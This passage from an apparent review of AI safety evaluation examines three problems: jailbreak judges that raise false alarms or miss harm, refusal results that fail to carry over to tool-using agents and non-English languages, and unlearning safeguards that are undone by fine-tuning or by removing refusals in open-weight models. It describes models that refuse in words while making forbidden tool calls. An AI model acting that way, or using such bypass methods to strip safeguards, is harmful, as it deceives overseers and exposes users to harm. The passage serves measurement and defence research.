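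The paper states that 78% of the responses were harmful and 22% harmless, but by its own counts, people rated 1,437 responses (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports that the number of responses fell as the harm rating rose.

Schwinn and colleagues calculated most of their accuracy figures on a subset of 2,746 responses, split equally between harmful and harmless for each pairing of model and attack, so guessing would score 50%. On direct requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma. Changing a judge's threshold would not have helped much. For example, JailJudge's AUC on Llama's responses ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG.

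The judges' accuracy also varied with the subject of the request, averaging 57% over all the requests and 70% over the 41 that were easiest to judge. Schwinn and colleagues propose those 41 as a more reliable benchmark, but they chose them by the judges' accuracy on the same data, so accuracy may be lower on new responses. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

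The main limit of the study is that people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. Most of the other responses were plain refusals, and labelling thousands of those would have used up the budget. Refusals are easy to judge, so the judges' accuracy over everything the models wrote would be much higher than a coin flip. The labellers also never saw the harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, so the study is much better evidence about false alarms than about missed harm. False alarms are still enough to distort a success rate, since only 22% of the StrongREJECT flags in this sample were correct.

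### How repeated sampling collects false alarms

Best-of-N can sample up to 10,000 responses per request, and testers usually count the attack as successful if the judge flags any of them. Suppose that a model always refuses, and that the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{N},$$

which is 63% after 1,000 responses and more than 99.99% after 10,000. The attack would then have a success rate of almost 100% against a model that never did anything harmful. In practice, errors on the same request tend to occur together, so the inflation would be smaller, but it still grows with the number of samples.

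In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. GCG-REINFORCE could also gain from a judge's errors, as the attacking model did in the StruQ tests. Mazeika and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they forbid researchers to optimise attacks against HarmBench's main judge and supply a second judge for that purpose.

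Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, ten flagged responses have a 92% chance of including at least one harmful one. But if the model refuses a particular request every time, all ten flags will be false alarms, so someone still has to read at least some of the responses.

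### Harm that judges miss

A judge can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 labelled responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. A person who labelled the new versions without seeing the judges' original labels agreed almost perfectly with the old labels, so the rewriting had barely changed how harmful the responses were.

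Retelling harmful responses as stories raised the number that the HarmBench judge missed from 6 to 18 out of 50 (12% to 36%). The miss rate rose from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma, Google's safety classifier, and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard, another open judge. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly less harm in the story versions but raised more false alarms. Reformatting the responses as bullet points made little difference to any of the four judges. The samples are small, but the tripling for the HarmBench judge is too large to dismiss, and many jailbreaks ask the model for a story.

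Ordinary chat models used as judges can miss far more. Gao gave three small chat models a short set of instructions and the same 596 responses, about 45% of which people had labelled harmful. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Gao's measured precision and recall.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate | Rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% | 44% |
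| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% | 3% |

The success rate for the same responses could therefore be 53% or 3%, depending on the judge. Gao did not tune the instructions, so better wording might have helped the chat models.

### Correcting a success rate for the judge's precision

Suppose testers try an attack once on each of 200 requests and the judge flags 120 responses, a reported success rate of 60%. People read 50 of the flagged responses, chosen at random, and find that 30 are harmful, so precision is about 60%. Both Gao and Schwinn and colleagues then multiply the two figures:

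$$0.60\times0.60=0.36.$$

The corrected success rate is 36%. With only 50 responses checked, precision could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, which puts the corrected rate between 28% and 44%. This correction removes false alarms but does not add back harmful responses the judge missed. To include those, the testers would also have to divide by recall, the share of harmful responses the judge catches. If recall is 90%, the estimate rises to 40%.

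Suppose a second attack has a reported rate of 45%, and people confirm 90% of its flags. Its corrected rate before allowing for recall is about 41%, so it is the stronger attack, although its reported rate was lower. If the testers had reused the first attack's precision, they would have got 27% and still ranked the second attack below the first.

A judge's precision can change even if its error rates stay the same. In Gao's data, the HarmBench judge flagged 97.4% of harmful responses and about 16% of harmless ones. Suppose a new defence cuts the true share of harmful responses from 45% to 10%. The judge would then flag 24% of responses, and only 40% of those flags would be right, because there are many more harmless responses to flag by mistake. Multiplying the 24% by the old precision of 83.5% would give an estimate of 20%, twice the true rate. A precision figure measured on an undefended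 model becomes less applicable as the defence improves.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made this correction on real data in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used WildGuard to classify whether 150 small language models had refused jailbreak prompts. In a sample of 383 responses, weighted to represent the whole set, WildGuard classified 54.9% as compliance and people classified 29.7% as compliance. Multiplying WildGuard's rate by its precision of 52.8% gives a corrected rate of 29.0%. This must be close to the human figure because both come from the same labels and WildGuard missed few compliant responses. It is harder to establish whether the same factor works elsewhere.

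For HarmBench's jailbreak prompts, an earlier audit of 12 of the 150 models put the judge's precision at 60.2%, and the audit of all 150 put it at 48.4%. Multiplying a reported rate of 50% by these estimates would reduce it to 30% or 24%. The second estimate has a wide margin of error, so part of the difference may be chance. In a separate check, Chang and colleagues labelled responses from four models trained with the same recipe. The judge scored two of them at the same compliance rate, 49.3%, but people put one at 26.7% and the other at 33.9%.

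*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a fuller formula, which amounts to solving Chouldechova and colleagues' equation for the reported rate, $R$, to find the true rate:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{R-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

In the example of the new defence, this formula gives the right answer of 10% because it allows for a change in the share of harmful responses. But it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that assumption on exam questions, with judges deciding whether answers were correct. On biology questions, the gap between one judge's true and false positive rates was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models could make the better model look worse,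 with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference.

The formula that corrects a judge's measured harm rate for its errors divides by the gap between the judge's true and false positive rates, so a small gap magnifies any mistake. If the gap is 0.1, an error of two percentage points in the false positive rate can shift the estimate by up to 20 points. The judges that Schwinn and colleagues tested had accuracies not far above 50% on balanced data. An accuracy of 54% corresponds to a gap of only 0.08, which makes the formula close to useless on responses like those. Testers would do better to have people label a fresh sample for each attack and model.

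### Whether stronger judges solve the problem

All four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are specialised open models, and some of them are old. A more capable model might follow detailed criteria better and recognise a dangerous recipe inside a story. Several papers from 2026 support this view. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, GPT-4 matched the majority verdict of three people on 96 of 100 responses. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* reports that GPT-4o rated 150 of 300 responses unsafe, while human graders rated 136 unsafe, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results to GPT-4o on a larger set. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 are no longer the strongest models available, so current ones may well do better.

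But the 100 responses seem to have been easy to grade, since the three people almost always agreed with each other. Errors that cancel out can also produce similar totals, such as 150 and 136, and two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes.

Newer judges can also become less reliable when the model being judged changes. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, found that GPT-4.1-mini agreed with people much less on responses from DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B than on those from other models. On the same two models, success rates differed by about 30% between two more recent judges. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model, so its results don't show that the best judges would fail in the same way.

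Better grading methods may help, in addition to bigger models. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes a "semantic reconstruction game" whose scores were closer to human ratings than those of StrongREJECT or a plain model judge. On StrongREJECT's labelled responses, the game's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.61 and 0.69. The plain judge scored between 0.07 and 0.58, depending on the model used.

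The evidence suggests that stronger judges make fewer errors, but it does not yet suggest that they are reliable on the disputed responses that decide a success rate. Schwinn and colleagues have published their labelled data, so researchers could test current models on those responses. *TRAP* (2026) takes a similar approach for its own attack. It gives GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 5 and three human annotators the same definition of success, and hides the judges' verdicts from the annotators.

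Even a perfect judge would need a settled definition of harm. When two researchers on Chang's team sorted 1,200 responses into refusals, harmful compliance, harmless compliance and incoherent text, they initially disagreed on 332. In most of the disagreements between refusal and harmless compliance, the same person chose refusal and the other chose compliance. A stronger model can apply either reading more consistently, but the testers have to choose between them.

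## Refusal tests written for English chat, used for tool-using agents and other languages

A refusal test gives a model harmful requests and counts how often it declines. Most of these tests use typed English requests and score only the text of the reply. This makes sense for a chatbot, which can only produce text. But developers now connect the same models to email accounts, databases and web browsers, and many people use them in other languages. If a company uses a refusal rate from English chat to judge a model's safety in these settings, it assumes that the model will decline just as often there.

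### Refusing in words while acting through a tool

An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that other software runs for the model. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call with the function's name and settings. An agent can therefore cause harm through its tool calls as well as its replies.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to "quietly" pull a patient's full record without an access request. The model replied that it could not, because that would violate the patient's privacy. In the same turn, it called the record-retrieval tool and requested protected health information. A judge that read only the reply would probably have counted this as a refusal.

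*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) found that models generally refuse less often as agents than as chatbots. The researchers wrote 110 malicious tasks, such as finding a forger on the dark web and ordering a fake passport by email, and similar requests that a chatbot could answer in text. They gave the agents imitation tools and scored most steps with fixed, hand-written checks. GPT-4o refused 73% of the chat requests and 50% of the agent tasks. Three Claude models also refused more in chat, but only by about seven percentage points, or a handful of tasks. With a jailbreak template added, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% in chat and 30% as an agent, while Claude 3 Haiku refused 73% in chat and 91% as an agent.

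The gap was larger for agents that operate a web browser. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that harmful requests succeeded 12% of the time against GPT-4o in chat and 74% of the time against a browser agent built on it, without any jailbreak. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar et al., 2025) reports that after people rewrote the requests, the GPT-4o agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours and an agent built on o1-preview, an early reasoning model, pursued 63.

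In *SafeArena*, Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025) gave web agents 250 harmful tasks on realistic copies of websites. The GPT-4o agent attempted 68.7% of the tasks and completed 34.7%, so lack of skill stopped it in about half of its attempts. But the study had no chat version of the same tasks, so we can't tell how many the model would have refused as a chatbot.

### Conditioned divergence

Comparing average refusal rates also doesn't show whether a model handles the same request differently in chat and as an agent. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of harmful requests in chat and, as an agent, makes unsafe tool calls on half of the same set. The unsafe calls could all be on requests it refused in chat, or all on requests it didn't refuse.

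Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. To compare chat with tool use, they presented each request in three versions: as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools and added pressure to comply. They used twenty fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected data or left out a required approval. These rules wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of the runs on benign requests.

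Let $R$ be the set of harmful requests that a model refused in chat, and $U$ the set for which it made an unsafe call when it had tools. Then

$$\text{conditioned divergence}=\frac{|R\cap U|}{|R|}.$$

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools, it made unsafe calls on about 150 of those 289 requests, or 52%.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls with tools | Conditioned divergence | Divergence under pressure |
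|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Each divergence figure has a margin of error of up to nine points. The Llama figure is even less certain, because Llama's rate of unsafe calls was 29% in this comparison but between 45% and 61% in other experiments in the same paper.

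Refusal in chat predicts behaviour with tools to some extent. The table implies that Llama made unsafe calls on about 48% of the requests it had not refused in chat and 23% of those it had refused. For Qwen, the figures are about 62% and 52%, so its chat refusals predicted very little about its behaviour with tools.

A model can have a low divergence without acting carefully. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so some of its apparent safety comes from using tools less in general.

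### Did the tools or the wording make the difference?

The three versions of a request differed in more than the tools. The chat prompts never mentioned tools, but the tool prompts often told the model to use a particular one. A model might comply because of that instruction rather than because it has tools. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these two explanations.

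*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on AgentHarm requests, keeping the wording of the requests fixed and changing only the instructions and tools around them. Without tools, the models refused between 73% and almost 100% of the harmful requests. Adding instructions that encouraged tool use, but no tools, made little difference. When the researchers made the tools visible but told the models to answer in ordinary English, refusal rates fell in all eight models, by 6 to 39 percentage points. When they told the models to use the tools, the total fall was 16 to 84 points.

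Llama 3.1 8B was affected most, refusing 94% of requests without tools, 55% with tools visible and 10% when told to act. For Gemma 4 12B, the rates were 94%, 87% and 78%. So the wording of the request can't explain the whole gap, although an explicit instruction to act widens it. The rates are still not measured in quite the same way, because a judge model scored the chat replies and a program checked the agents' output for tool calls.

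A chatbot may also decline because it can't do what the user asks. In one harmful request, Gupta and colleagues asked five models to pull a student's academic history and send it to the user's personal email. All five declined in chat, and Llama replied only that it couldn't fulfil the request. It had no tools, so it couldn't have fulfilled a harmless version either. If some chat refusals are statements of inability, they inflate both the chat refusal rate and the divergence. Andriushchenko and colleagues avoided this problem because their chat requests needed no tools, and they still found a gap for GPT-4o.

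### Six frontier models in early 2026

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models in February 2026 on scenarios from six regulated fields. Most scenarios used a jailbreak, such as asking the model to play a character who ignores the rules. For each run, they recorded whether the model attempted a forbidden tool call and whether it refused in its final reply.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral instructions | No forbidden call, safety instructions | Refusal and forbidden call in the same run, neutral instructions |
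|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 21% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 4% |

The last column is not a conditioned divergence. Cartagena and Teixeira did not run a chat-only version, so we can't tell from their figures what these models would have refused without tools. But a written refusal can be unreliable. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden tool call alongside 211 of its 266 written refusals (79%), compared with 7% for Claude.

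Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound. The model makes its calls before writing its final reply, so it may have fetched a record, seen what it contained and declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira still count the call as a violation, because in a real system the query would already have reached the database. This rule is reasonable for a hospital that forbids unauthorised access, but the harm is smaller than if the user had received the record.

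They attribute Claude's lead mostly to its avoidance of tools. Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time. This explanation seems a little harsh on Claude, since an agent should make no calls in response to a harmful request. Whether Claude's avoidance of tools reflects good judgement depends on how readily it uses them for legitimate work.

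Half of the prompts in the experiment named the tool to use, and half described only the goal. Naming the tool made a significant difference of ten points for GPT-5.2, but no significant difference for the other five models.

The developer's instructions to the model mattered more. Telling models to check that an action was authorised raised the share of safe runs by 15 to 42 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues found a similar effect: divergence fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen. A developer can also use separate software to block forbidden calls. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, blocking under neutral instructions reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, although the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. Most of these six models now have successors, which may behave differently.

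### Why refusals fail to carry over

Rodríguez and colleagues found evidence that models still recognise a harmful request when it arrives alongside a list of tools. The researchers could distinguish harmful requests from benign ones by a signal in the model's internal activity just before its first word, and this worked nearly as well with tools as without. But when the signal was equally strong, the models refused less often with tools. Refusals with tools were also easier to overcome. Among requests that Qwen3-8B refused in both settings, 40 steps of the GCG attack overcame 92% of the refusals with tools and 25% of those in chat.

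Gupta and colleagues found that an internal signal linked to refusal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of their five models. Restoring it to its chat level prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models. It prevented 90% in Gemma, but almost entirely by stopping the model from calling tools. The signal therefore explains at most part of the gap.

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that developers train models mainly to write safe text, and that this training only partly affects which tools the models call. The experiments fit this hypothesis but don't prove it, and Rodríguez and colleagues could not tell which stage of training produces the gap between text and tool calls.

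*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives more general reasons to expect a difference. It criticises tests that ask a model what it would do in a described situation, because an agent reads much longer and messier inputs, has many more possible actions, reacts to the results of earlier steps, and runs inside software that adds planning and memory. A refusal test is better evidence than such a questionnaire because it records a real refusal instead of a prediction. But it usually records a single reply to a short message, so the same differences apply.

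### Zero failures in English, 35 in five other languages

A good refusal result in one language can also fail to carry over to another. Gaikwad gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, 75 harmful requests from HarmBench in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier, flagged none of the 75 answers to the English requests and 35 of the 375 answers (9.3%) to the translated ones.

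The English result alone gives a 95% upper bound of about 3.9% on the failure rate, using the same calculation as for the chatbot at the start. The rate in the other languages was more than twice as high, and even the lowest, 6.7% in Tagalog, was above the bound. The calculation was correct, but it covered only requests in English.

The 375 prompts are not independent, because they are the same 75 requests in five translations. This is only a limited problem, because each language had between five and eight flagged answers, and a difference as large as seven against none between two sets of 75 requests would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

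An attacker can also choose the language. Swahili and Bengali each had eight flagged answers, so if the classifier was right, an attacker who tried all five languages would have succeeded on at least 8 of the 75 requests (11%). The number would be 35 (47%) if no request produced a flagged answer in more than one language.

The result holds only if the classifier is accurate in these languages, and nobody who speaks them checked its labels. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 11 in these languages and none in English, a model that was equally safe in all six languages would produce the same result. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof and warns against relying on any single percentage. A partial check on the translations changed the rate for each language by at most 2.4 percentage points, but there was no similar check on the classifier.

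Gaikwad nevertheless treats the rates as a lower bound, arguing that English-centred safety filters do much worse on text fully adapted to African languages. This is plausible for the effect of translation, but false alarms would make the measured rates too high. The test covered only one small, old model, so the result is weak evidence about current frontier models.

The paper contrasts its 9.3% with a 79% jailbreak rate that Yong and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023 using translated requests. Gaikwad suggests that two more years of multilingual safety training explain the lower figure. Training may well have helped, but the figures come from different models and separate experiments, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

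### Requests written by native speakers

Machine translation is cheap and lets testers compare the same request across languages, but it can lose slang, local references and euphemisms. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that some harmful requests change meaning in translation. If translation garbles a harmful request into a harmless one, a model's answer to it shouldn't count as a safety failure.

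Newer benchmarks rely more on native speakers. *LSR* (2026) uses requests written directly in four West African languages, with framings that a native speaker might choose. Refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in those languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes IndoSafety, which covers Indonesian and three regional languages. IndoSafety includes local risks, such as regional separatism and ethnic tension, that a translated English list would probably miss. Native speakers wrote and checked the requests and corrected the machine translations used for the regional languages.

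This realism makes the comparison less controlled. If the Hausa request is framed differently from the English one, a lower refusal rate could come from the framing as well as the language. The reworded tool prompts had the same weakness. Gaikwad cites a larger example, an automated method that found up to 195% more failures in other languages than in English. The method compared long conversations in those languages with single messages in English, so both the language and the length of the exchange changed.

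*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) aims for both realism and control. It builds harmful and benign requests in 60 languages from the same templates, and requires translations to preserve the harmful intent.

A low refusal rate also doesn't measure harm directly. A model with poor Igbo may answer a harmful request with a muddled paragraph that neither refuses nor helps. *AfriGuard* (2026) notes that models can also give harmful information after an apparent refusal, or reject harmless requests. It describes another African benchmark, TukaBench, that includes harmless requests to catch such rejections. For *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, a native-speaking author checked a sample of the judge's verdicts.

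### Agents in several languages

Government institutes from several countries have combined both changes by testing agents in more than one language. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the agents passed about 40% of the safety tests in English, which was only slightly better overall than in other languages and in some cases worse. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in an earlier joint exercise that used conversational tasks. The two exercises used different models and topics, so part of that drop may have nothing to do with tools. But the result suggests that English is not always the safest language for an agent, and that when agents do poorly in English, their scores in other languages can be only slightly lower.

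The designers of English chat tests can fairly say they built them for chatbots, and later designers have stated their tests' limits. Andriushchenko and colleagues list English-only prompts as a limitation of AgentHarm, and Cartagena and Teixeira do the same for their own benchmark. The time and money needed for new tests are a weaker excuse for relying on the old results. Gaikwad's experiment took about two hours on a laptop, and Cartagena and Teixeira spent about $120 on access to the six models.

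## Tests of removed knowledge built for prompting, used for models with public weights

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still obtain it. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge from a trained model. Researchers have mostly tested unlearning by asking the altered model questions. This test suits a model that a company hosts, because outsiders can only send it prompts. It is much weaker evidence about an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change.

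### From deleting personal data to removing dangerous knowledge

Interest in unlearning grew with privacy laws. Under the GDPR, people can ask a company to delete their personal data, but a model that trained on the data may still have memorised them. The company could train a new model without those records, but this is expensive for a large model, and unlearning promises the same result for less. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, describe the ideal as a model that nobody can distinguish from one retrained without the data. If $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the training data, $F$ the records to forget and $U$ the unlearning procedure, the aim is

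$$U\big(A(D),F\big)\approx A(D\setminus F).$$

Training is partly random, so $\approx$ means both sides produce nearly the same range of models. In a small experiment, testers can check this by training the model that the right-hand side describes. Auditors who can't afford to retrain a large model have to rely on indirect evidence such as membership inference.

This standard requires a list of what to forget. One person's data can be listed as a set of records, but nobody has such a list for knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous, because that knowledge is spread over research papers, textbooks and web pages. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because it involves specific, identifiable data. They warn that a model that has lost dangerous knowledge may be able to reconstruct it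 from the harmless knowledge it keeps.

Researchers who wanted to remove hazardous knowledge therefore needed another sign of success. They counted removal as successful if the model's accuracy fell on multiple-choice questions about the hazardous subject and stayed steady on everything else.

### The WMDP exam and the RMU method

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a multiple-choice test and a method for making models fail it. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The version in common use has 3,668 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so guessing scores 25%. Experts wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. To avoid publishing a guide for attackers, they asked about knowledge that comes before, or is closely related to, dangerous knowledge.

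Li and colleagues checked this substitution with 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. The researchers concluded that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. They did not claim that a high score makes a model dangerous. Whether such scores predict what people can do in a laboratory is a separate question.

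Their method, now known as RMU, trains the model further on two kinds of text. In outline, it minimises

$$\big\|h(x_{\text{hazard}})-t\big\|^2+\alpha\,\big\|h(x_{\text{ordinary}})-h_0(x_{\text{ordinary}})\big\|^2.$$

Here $h$ is the internal activity of the altered model, $h_0$ is that of the original, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The target $t$ disrupts the model's processing, so the first term makes the model handle hazardous text badly. The second term keeps its handling of ordinary text unchanged. The formula doesn't require the parameters to stop storing the hazardous knowledge.

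An early version of the method cut the biology score of Yi-34B, an open-weight model, from 76.3% to 30.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. Li and colleagues also tested the altered model with simple classifiers that read its internal activity, and these could recover the answers only slightly more often than chance. GCG, the gradient attack on text, made the original model answer two hazardous questions in fewer than 50 steps, but the altered model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

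These tests fitted the paper's threat model, in which a company hosts the model and attackers see only its output. Li and colleagues also tested the open-weight case by taking a model that had undergone unlearning and training it further on cybersecurity text. Its score recovered, and they stated that the method does not reduce the risk from open models. They also warned that relying on WMDP alone could create a "false sense" of safety after unlearning.

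### Ten examples that restore the score

Łucki and colleagues tested RMU as someone with access to the model's parameters could. Using Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, they compared RMU with NPO, a general-purpose unlearning method, and with ordinary refusal training on the same hazardous subjects. They then trained each altered model on ten text examples that did not overlap with the hazardous material.

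| Treatment | WMDP biology | WMDP biology after ten examples | MMLU before the ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | – | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 49.7% |

Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among the four options. If its accuracy is $a$, the share of answers it knows is $(a-0.25)/0.75$. By this estimate, the original model knew 53% of the answers, the RMU model appeared to know 7%, and ten examples raised that share to 49%.

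The biology exam has 1,273 questions, so the RMU model got about 400 more right after the extra training. Ten examples that don't cover the tested material can't have taught it 400 answers. The answers must still have been in its parameters, and the training only removed whatever was blocking them. This is even clearer from a test in which Łucki and colleagues changed no parameters and only cancelled certain patterns in the model's internal activity while it was running. Its accuracy rose to 64.7%, about the same as before unlearning.

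The refusal training row shows why the exam could not have revealed the problem. Nobody expects refusal training to erase knowledge, yet it lowered the score slightly more than either unlearning method did. The exam takes whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, which was meant to reveal knowledge even in a model that refuses to answer. A score near 25% could therefore mean that the knowledge is gone or that it is merely blocked.

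Scores recovered less after NPO than after the other two treatments, which Łucki and colleagues take as a sign that NPO removes knowledge more deeply. But NPO also damaged general ability more than RMU did. The recovered scores don't prove that an attacker would have a useful assistant, because with some of the attacks, a model could pick the right option while still writing gibberish.

Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that RMU's designers assumed a weaker attacker. They object to calling the result "removal", because a model without the knowledge would withstand a stronger attacker too. Exam accuracy is still a standard measure. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) proposes a new unlearning method, with RMU as the baseline. It judges forgetting by the accuracy of two open-weight models on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions.

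### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Other researchers accepted that attackers would modify the model and tried to build safeguards that last. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, which simulates attacks during training. For each simulated attack $a$, it adjusts the original parameters $\theta$ so that the attacked model $a(\theta)$ still lacks the hazardous ability:

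$$\min_\theta\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{safe}}(a(\theta))\big]+L_{\text{general}}(\theta).$$

The first term is an average over the simulated attacks, and the second preserves general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues then tested the resulting Llama 3 8B model against up to 26 attacks, each of which trained it further, usually for 500 steps. The table gives accuracy on WMDP before the attacks and average accuracy after them.

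| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before | RMU, after | TAR, before | TAR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

This test was far more demanding than asking the unmodified model questions, and TAR did much better on it than RMU. TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

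An attacker can keep the best result of many attempts, so an average over attacks understates the risk. If 22 of the 26 attacks on the biology safeguard had left accuracy at 28.1% and the other four had restored it to 70.5%, the average would have been only 34.6%. Tamirisa and colleagues did report each attack separately. Nearly all left accuracy close to chance, but TAR was less reliable against methods that train only a small part of the model, and against some training speeds unlike those in its simulations. They also said they had considered only attacks by further training, not jailbreaks.

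Later tests have been harder on such safeguards. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAMPERBENCH* that each defence came with its own attacks and measures, so the claims could not be compared. They cite a review which found that defence papers often report resistance to thousands of training steps, while other researchers found the limit to be several hundred. Their common test, published in February 2026, covers 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, and nine kinds of modification. For each pairing of model and modification, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general exam.

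The StrongREJECT judge scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, and each of the 21 models reached at least 0.74 under its most effective attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model undefended. However, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the general exam before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped slightly on one and not at all on the other two.

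The highest of 40 scores is also more likely to be one the judge set too high by mistake, as with repeated sampling of answers. The exact figures are therefore probably a little high, but this is unlikely to change the overall picture. The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, in which only 2% of the training data were harmful. After some tuning, a defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such methods might help against careless modification, but not against someone determined to remove the safeguards.

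*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) reported a more basic gap. A model usually has the harmful knowledge already, so an attacker may only need to stop it refusing, but safeguards such as TAR assume that the attacker will train it to do harm. Well-known methods stop a model refusing without any training, and anyone with the parameters can use them, but nobody had systematically tried them on these safeguards.

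On one set of harmful requests, the more effective of two such methods raised the success rate from 13% to 85% for an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For the same model with SEAM, a safeguard designed so that harmful training ruins the model, the rate rose from 2% to 73%. With TAR, it rose from 5% to 26%, so TAR still gave some protection. Across all the safeguarded models and request sets, success rates reached between 16% and 96%.

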